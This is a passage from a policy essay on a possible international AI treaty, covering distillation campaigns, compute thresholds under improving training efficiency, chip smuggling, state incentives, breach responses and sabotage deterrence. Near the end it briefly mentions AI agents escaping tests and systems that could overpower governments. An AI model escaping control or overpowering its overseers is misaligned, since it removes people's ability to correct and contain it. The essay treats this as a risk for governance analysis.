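In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the original model's weights, so protecting them doesn't prevent this. The authority could instead make it a condition of the release license that the company identify its customers and look for accounts that work together.

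On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. He accused mostly China-based groups of copying American models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Richman's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026) reports that the memo mentions tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million messages with its model Claude, according to The Next Web.

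China's foreign ministry called the White House charge "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*. A Fudan University commentary treats the charge as a pretext for a new round of technology controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and outsiders would need its account records to check the numbers.

If the numbers are right, the campaign was large enough to matter. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples from its own model R1 to teach smaller models to reason, and this campaign collected 20 times as many, 16 million. Yet each fraudulent account would have averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer might reach in a few weeks. A company that examined accounts one at a time could easily miss the campaign.

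Distillation probably narrows the gap without closing it. Kratsios says the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Filters should also keep some dangerous material out of the copied answers, although general reasoning skills would still transfer. It is unknown how many months distillation takes off the gap.

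Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that a U.S. House committee advanced in April. It would publicly list organizations that copy models and authorize sanctions against them. Under a treaty, each state could instead forbid its own developers to distill foreign models without permission. Auditors would then have to search a developer's training data for another model's answers, which are hard to recognize once someone has rewritten them.

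### Cheaper training and a fixed threshold

A compute threshold works only while a dangerous model takes more compute than the threshold allows. Suppose that with today's methods, a certain dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training. If better methods divide the necessary compute by *g* every year, then after *t* years it takes

C(t) = 10^26 / gᵗ

If methods become three times as efficient each year, the ability will take 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, after two years. A thousand of the invented company's chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so they could do that much computation in 322 days, compared with almost eight years using today's methods.

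| Improvement per year | Compute needed after two years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | About 2 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 322 days |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 80 days |
| Tenfold | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. A 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers found that it had halved about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months (about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). Epoch AI has also put the rate at about sixfold a year, again with wide uncertainty. The difference is large for a treaty. At threefold a year, the compute needed for the dangerous ability would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 25 months, and at sixfold after 15.

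Some newer models already outscore GPT-4 with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and the model scores about 126 on Epoch's index. Eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 took only 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP each, but all score above 140. The EU's threshold would cover GPT-4 but none of the eight, unless the European Commission designated one individually. The American proposals that start at 10^26 FLOP would cover none of the nine.

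A closer pair of models shows how quickly the compute needed for a given score can fall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 142.0. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the compute. The comparison is only a rough measure of better methods, because the compute figures are estimates, the scores are uncertain by several points, and distillation may have helped.

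Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But they would have to lower it to keep covering systems with the same dangerous ability. A treaty could use two thresholds, a rising one for the full set of audits and a falling one for mandatory registration. However, the falling threshold would eventually cover universities and ordinary companies, and at some point inspectors couldn't keep up.

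### Smuggled chips

Better methods also make each smuggled chip more useful. If methods improve threefold a year, 1,000 chips will be able to do two years from now what takes 9,000 today. Export licenses and a chip register are meant to stop smuggling, but so far some chips have got past them.

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than the invented company's whole cluster, although the smuggled chips would have gone to many buyers. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records.

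Court cases reveal only part of the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, or roughly 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Chinese buyers could also get chips legally, since by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales to them of several times as many chips as the think tank's middle estimate.

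### Why plutonium is easier to contain

AI model weights can be copied, which makes their theft harder to reverse than the theft of plutonium. A thief with 8 kg of plutonium has roughly enough for one bomb and needs another 8 kg for a second, either from another theft or from a reactor and a separation plant. Police can end the danger by recovering the metal, but if they recover a drive of stolen weights, they can't know how many copies the thief made first. For the same reason, a country couldn't prove that it had given up its weights. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check its stock of enriched uranium, but inspectors can't confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a file.

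Plutonium also doesn't become more potent with time. The IAEA has used the figure of 8 kg for decades. If bomb designs had improved at the same threefold annual rate, the figure would have fallen to 0.9 kg after two years, and inspectors would have had to remeasure every store with more precise instruments.

Chips resemble nuclear material more closely than weights do, because they are scarce, physical and hard to make. A treaty could therefore slow the training of new dangerous models, but it would do much less to control copies of existing ones. This makes publishing weights the most important decision in the licensing chain, and the one where an error would do the most harm.

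### How much delay controls could buy

Supporters of controls can accept most of the evidence that advanced AI spreads despite them and still want controls. Training frontier models takes very large computing clusters, and Belfield thinks that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. Few organizations could pay for a run that size or hide it. Other developers may eventually match the dangerous abilities of today's models, but a government can use the time before then to prepare.

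Mythos Preview is the best example so far. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the model's announcement, they judged that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building attacks. This account comes from Anthropic, which made the decision to restrict access. Finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, so defenders gain from a delay only if they also deliver repairs quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

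Under present conditions, the evidence suggests that open-weight models trail equivalent closed models by roughly three to eight months, and by four to seven months in hacking. That is long enough to patch many widely used programs, but too short to replace old hospital computers or to develop and produce a vaccine against a new pathogen.

A treaty that stopped publication, theft and distillation everywhere could delay the spread of advanced AI for longer, but how much longer would depend on how many chips inspectors missed. With 10,000 hidden chips, a developer could repeat the invented company's run in about nine months. With 1,000, it would finish soonest by waiting for better methods before it started. Including the wait, that would take about 2.9 years if methods improved threefold a year, or about two years if they improved sixfold. A delay of two or three years is therefore a hopeful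 estimate, because it assumes that every other route is closed. Until a treaty achieves that, governments should plan for a delay of months.

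## Why states would join, comply or leave

A government that joined an AI treaty would accept limits on its own companies and visits from foreign inspectors. In return, the treaty would delay the spread of dangerous models by months, or two or three years at best. The NPT shows that states sometimes accept an unequal deal, since most of its members gave up nuclear weapons permanently while five countries kept theirs. But it is a weaker precedent for AI, because almost every government wants AI and many NPT members had never wanted a bomb.

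### What each group would give up

The United States and China have the most to lose. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (Korea Times, 2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. A treaty copied from the NPT would exempt the two countries from inspection, but the licensing chain would involve letting foreigners check their developers.

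Countries with some AI capacity, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea, would give up less by joining, because few of them can afford to compete at the frontier. They worry more about depending on someone else's models. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had to disable the models, as Andrea Miotti of ControlAI recalls in Persuasion. A foreign hospital that relied on one of them would have lost access. A treaty that protected members from such a cutoff would offer them something they can't get now.

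Countries with no AI industry would give up almost nothing today by joining, but their membership matters because a developer refused a license in one country could rent a data center in another. Chinese companies already rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A country with cheap electricity could earn good money from such customers, so it would want something in return for turning them away.

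These countries would probably ask for wider access to AI, judging by a recent UN vote. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft resolution that calls for such access and warns against monopolies. The Russian outlet CNews reports that the vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, and that Western governments objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose stated aims include making AI beneficial, safe and fair. In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Governments that can get help from this organization without admitting inspectors will expect a treaty that requires inspections to offer them more.

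### What could replace nuclear cooperation

Most countries like the IAEA because it helps them with things like radiotherapy and power plants, as Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on nuclear risks, explained in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* in 2023. In the same article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested giving treaty members easier access to very capable models for peaceful work. Robichaud wasn't sure that this required a treaty, since companies might sell AI widely anyway. The June 2026 cutoff weakens his objection, because companies can sell access but can't promise that their government will let them continue.

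| Benefit | Can suppliers take it back? | How it could spread dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the best models over the internet | Yes, at once | Distillation |
| Early access for a member's cyber defenders | Yes, but they keep what they have learned | Someone uses the flaws they find for attacks |
| Chips | Only future deliveries | The member trains its own dangerous model |
| Model weights | No | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
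| Training and equipment for auditors | Mostly no | Secret test questions on weapons leak |

Internet access is the safest benefit to offer, and withdrawing it would be a quick penalty for cheating. But because it could be withdrawn so quickly, a cautious government wouldn't want its hospitals to depend on it.

Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor, for members that lose their usual supply for political reasons. AI treaty members could pay for a similar reserve of computing power. Ten thousand chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $175 million a year. The chips could be spread over several countries and run audited models for essential services during a dispute. However, developers would have to store model weights at those sites, which would give thieves another target.

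Early access for defenders may be worth more to most members. If a country's banks and power companies could use the best closed model on the first day, they would have roughly four to seven months to repair their software before attackers could download a similar model. Anthropic chose which defenders got Mythos Preview first, but under a treaty every member could nominate some of its own.

### Would the leaders accept limits?

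Rivals have usually limited important weapons when they were about equally strong. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, points out that SALT II, START and New START set identical limits for both sides. He finds no case in which two unequal states agreed to restrict a critical technology and the stronger one gave up its advantage.

Weaker states have occasionally accepted lower limits than their rivals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to 315,000 tons of battleships and other large warships, while Britain and the United States could each have 525,000. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving. A treaty that froze today's computing power would give China a ratio of about one to five, which is worse than Japan's three to five.

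Mahmood reports estimates that American laboratories are now six to twelve months ahead of China's. Some American policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China would then settle quickly for fear of a worse deal later. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that makes it permanently second, and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides.

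But China can make threats too. It can restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centers need many Chinese components. When Washington tightened its chip controls on November 16, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China is also ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy, because it wants to build its own. If it succeeds, a threat to cut off chips will be less effective in a few years, which is a reason not to wait.

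Licensing has an advantage over a cap because it doesn't fix any country's rank. The United States and China could apply the same conditions to every training run above the threshold. China could still try to catch up and the United States could still try to stay ahead, as long as their developers met those conditions. Inspections would still be the main difficulty.

### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

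Neither the Chinese nor the US government wants to slow AI development. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fear-mongering", as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. President Trump called the fears a hoax, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

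The United States and China disagree about global rules. On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Council to support licensing of frontier AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned it against letting dialogue drift toward "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. A treaty that required licensing without slowing anyone down would fit China's public position better than America's. But China's support for cooperation may not extend to letting foreign inspectors into its data centers, which is much harder than endorsing cooperation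 in a speech.

Two days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents the channel would cover. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

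On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. For a licensing treaty, this exchange could be the most useful part of the dialogue, because audit commissions in both countries would need common scoring rules. Neither country would have to share test results at first.

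Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a person should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that nobody should launch a major operation without one. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The understanding may still influence how officers plan. But without a text, either government can later decide what "major" meant, and an inspector would have nothing to check. At the same summit, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching.

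Chinese experts repeated their country's objection to a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao doesn't speak for the government. He also said that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy, which leaves some room for audits.

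UN officials want more than either power has offered. On November 24, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks, and independent oversight, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Latvia, which chaired the Security Council that month, said the Council doesn't intend to write global AI rules, which it considers the General Assembly's job, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The Assembly's resolutions generally don't bind governments.

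If the UN Security Council were willing, it could require every country to license frontier AI without waiting for each one to join a treaty. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 ordered every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control the materials for making them. A similar resolution on AI wouldn't create inspectors, and the United States or China could veto it.

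### Responding to a breach

Suppose inspectors find that country A hid a training run. Other members could respond in several ways, from a public report to military force.

- **Report it.** Publication costs little and warns everyone, but it may embarrass a government without changing its plans.
- **Withdraw benefits.** Suppliers could end country A's special access to foreign models within hours. This would hurt a country that depends on them and hardly affect one with its own.
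- **Stop chips or close markets.** Both take longer to hurt, and other members lose business too.
- **Impose wider sanctions.** The Security Council can make them binding, but the United States and China can each block them.
- **Sabotage or attack the project.** This might stop a run before it finishes, or start a war.

The penalties that work best against small countries are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Each would have to deter the other from breaking the treaty mainly by being able to resume the race to develop advanced AI.

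A simple model shows how quickly they would have to respond. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points a month to each side, an open race 1 point, and a secret race against a rival that holds back 5 points. A cheater gains 2 points a month until its rival responds, and then loses 2 points a month compared with continued restraint. Let *q* be the chance that the competition is still open from one month to the next, and *k* the number of months before the rival responds. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

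qᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If there is a 5 percent chance each month that the competition ends, *q* is 0.95 and the rival has about 13 months to find the violation and respond. If the chance is 10 percent, it has about six months. The points are invented, and a state would have an even stronger reason to cheat if winning gave it a permanent advantage. But the model shows why good inspections can fail if the response to a violation is slow.

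| Event | Time taken | Runs of 29 days that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a file the size of Kimi K3 at one gigabit a second | About 3.5 hours | None |
| Notice to leave the NPT | Three months | 3 |
| Iran, first finding of non-compliance to first UN sanctions | 15 months | 15 |
| Iran, 2025 finding to the vote to report it to the Council | 454 days | 15 |

Both Iranian cases took longer than the 13 months in the model, and the second had only reached a vote to report Iran to the Security Council. If enforcement of a treaty had to wait for the Security Council, a country would have time to train, copy and improve an AI model before anyone imposed a penalty.

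A three-month withdrawal clause would cause a similar problem. A member could import chips, learn from other countries' safety experts and then give notice. Three months later, the treaty would no longer limit what it trained. Longer notice would help, and the naval treaty's two years is a better precedent than the NPT's three months. Suppliers could also sell chips on the condition that inspections continue even if the buyer leaves the treaty. A determined government would ignore that condition, as North Korea ignored demands to return to the NPT, and no clause could make it give back weights it had already copied. But its refusal to admit inspectors would at least be an early warning.

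### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals may restrain each other even without a treaty. If one state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, the others have strong reason to stop it, because they are in danger if it succeeds and also if it loses control of the AI. They could spy on the project, disrupt its training with cyberattacks, and ultimately bomb its data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

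*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments make the threat of sabotage against rivals' AI projects more predictable by explaining in advance which steps they would take and by building data centers away from cities. It would combine deterrence with tight control of chips and model weights, to keep them from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Much of the plan is therefore compatible with licensing, though it relies more on rivals' fear of one another than on inspectors' reports.

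Physical attacks on data centers are possible. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones badly damaged three centers belonging to the Russian company Yandex, but Russia and Ukraine were already at war. It would be far more dangerous for the United States or China to bomb the other's data centers, since both have nuclear weapons and the country attacked might retaliate.

Cyberattacks are less risky but may not achieve much. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer saves copies of its unfinished model, so it can resume after an interruption. If saboteurs destroyed half of the invented company's chips halfway through its training run, the rest could finish about two weeks late. At $30,000 per chip, the company would lose about $1.5 billion worth of chips.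 Damage to the site's power supply might cause a much longer delay.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or be confident enough that sabotage would work, for the threat of sabotage to deter. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies might miss a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for one and provoke an unnecessary conflict.

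The second mistake could be common. Suppose 2 percent of large training runs are bids for dominance, and an agency recognizes 80 percent of those but wrongly raises the alarm over 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, it would correctly identify 16 and wrongly suspect 49. If each alarm led to an attack, about three out of four attacks would hit a project that wasn't a bid for dominance.

A licensing treaty could make deterrence safer. If country A declared a training run in advance and let inspectors watch it, a nervous rival would have less reason to attack, though it would also learn which site to target.

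### How far apart the two sides really are

A skeptic could argue that the United States and China would sign only a treaty too weak to matter. The leader wants to stay ahead and the follower won't accept second place, so any limit that satisfies one side looks unfair to the other. Even the Americans most worried about AI want to keep the lead. Neither government trusts the other's regulators, and the hardware that might verify compliance without that trust mostly doesn't exist yet. Each also knows that a secret training run would be most valuable while the other side was obeying the rules.

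One reason to hope the United States and China will cooperate is that some dangers threaten both, such as terrorists using a stolen model to make a pathogen or an AI agent escaping from a test. Mahmood notes that China's top spy chief has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule, and Mint reports that China's internet regulator has warned about losing control of the technology. Miotti argues that no government has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower it. That would be a very strong reason to cooperate if leaders believed such a system was close, but Trump says he doesn't believe it is.

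The most prominent recent proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It calls for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

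The order of the steps makes sense because evaluators who already worked inside the companies could later collect evidence for a treaty. But Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. The state-backed Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Anthropic would profit from some of these measures, which makes that accusation easier to believe in Beijing. A Chinese official could reasonably object to slowing down under an agreement designed to keep China behind.

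Researchers are looking for a smaller agreement that both the United States and China could accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western experts, argue that verification could make more cooperation possible on risks that cross borders. The two governments could begin by declaring large training runs in advance, a measure Daley considers, while continuing to compete in AI development.

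The NPT began as a deal between rivals. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, American and Soviet negotiators presented identical drafts because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The United States and China could find a similar common interest in keeping advanced AI from everyone else, with only light checks on themselves. That may be the easiest deal for them to reach, but other countries would have good reason to refuse it. Those countries could withhold their membership, access to their markets and help with the chip supply unless American and Chinese data centers were inspected too.
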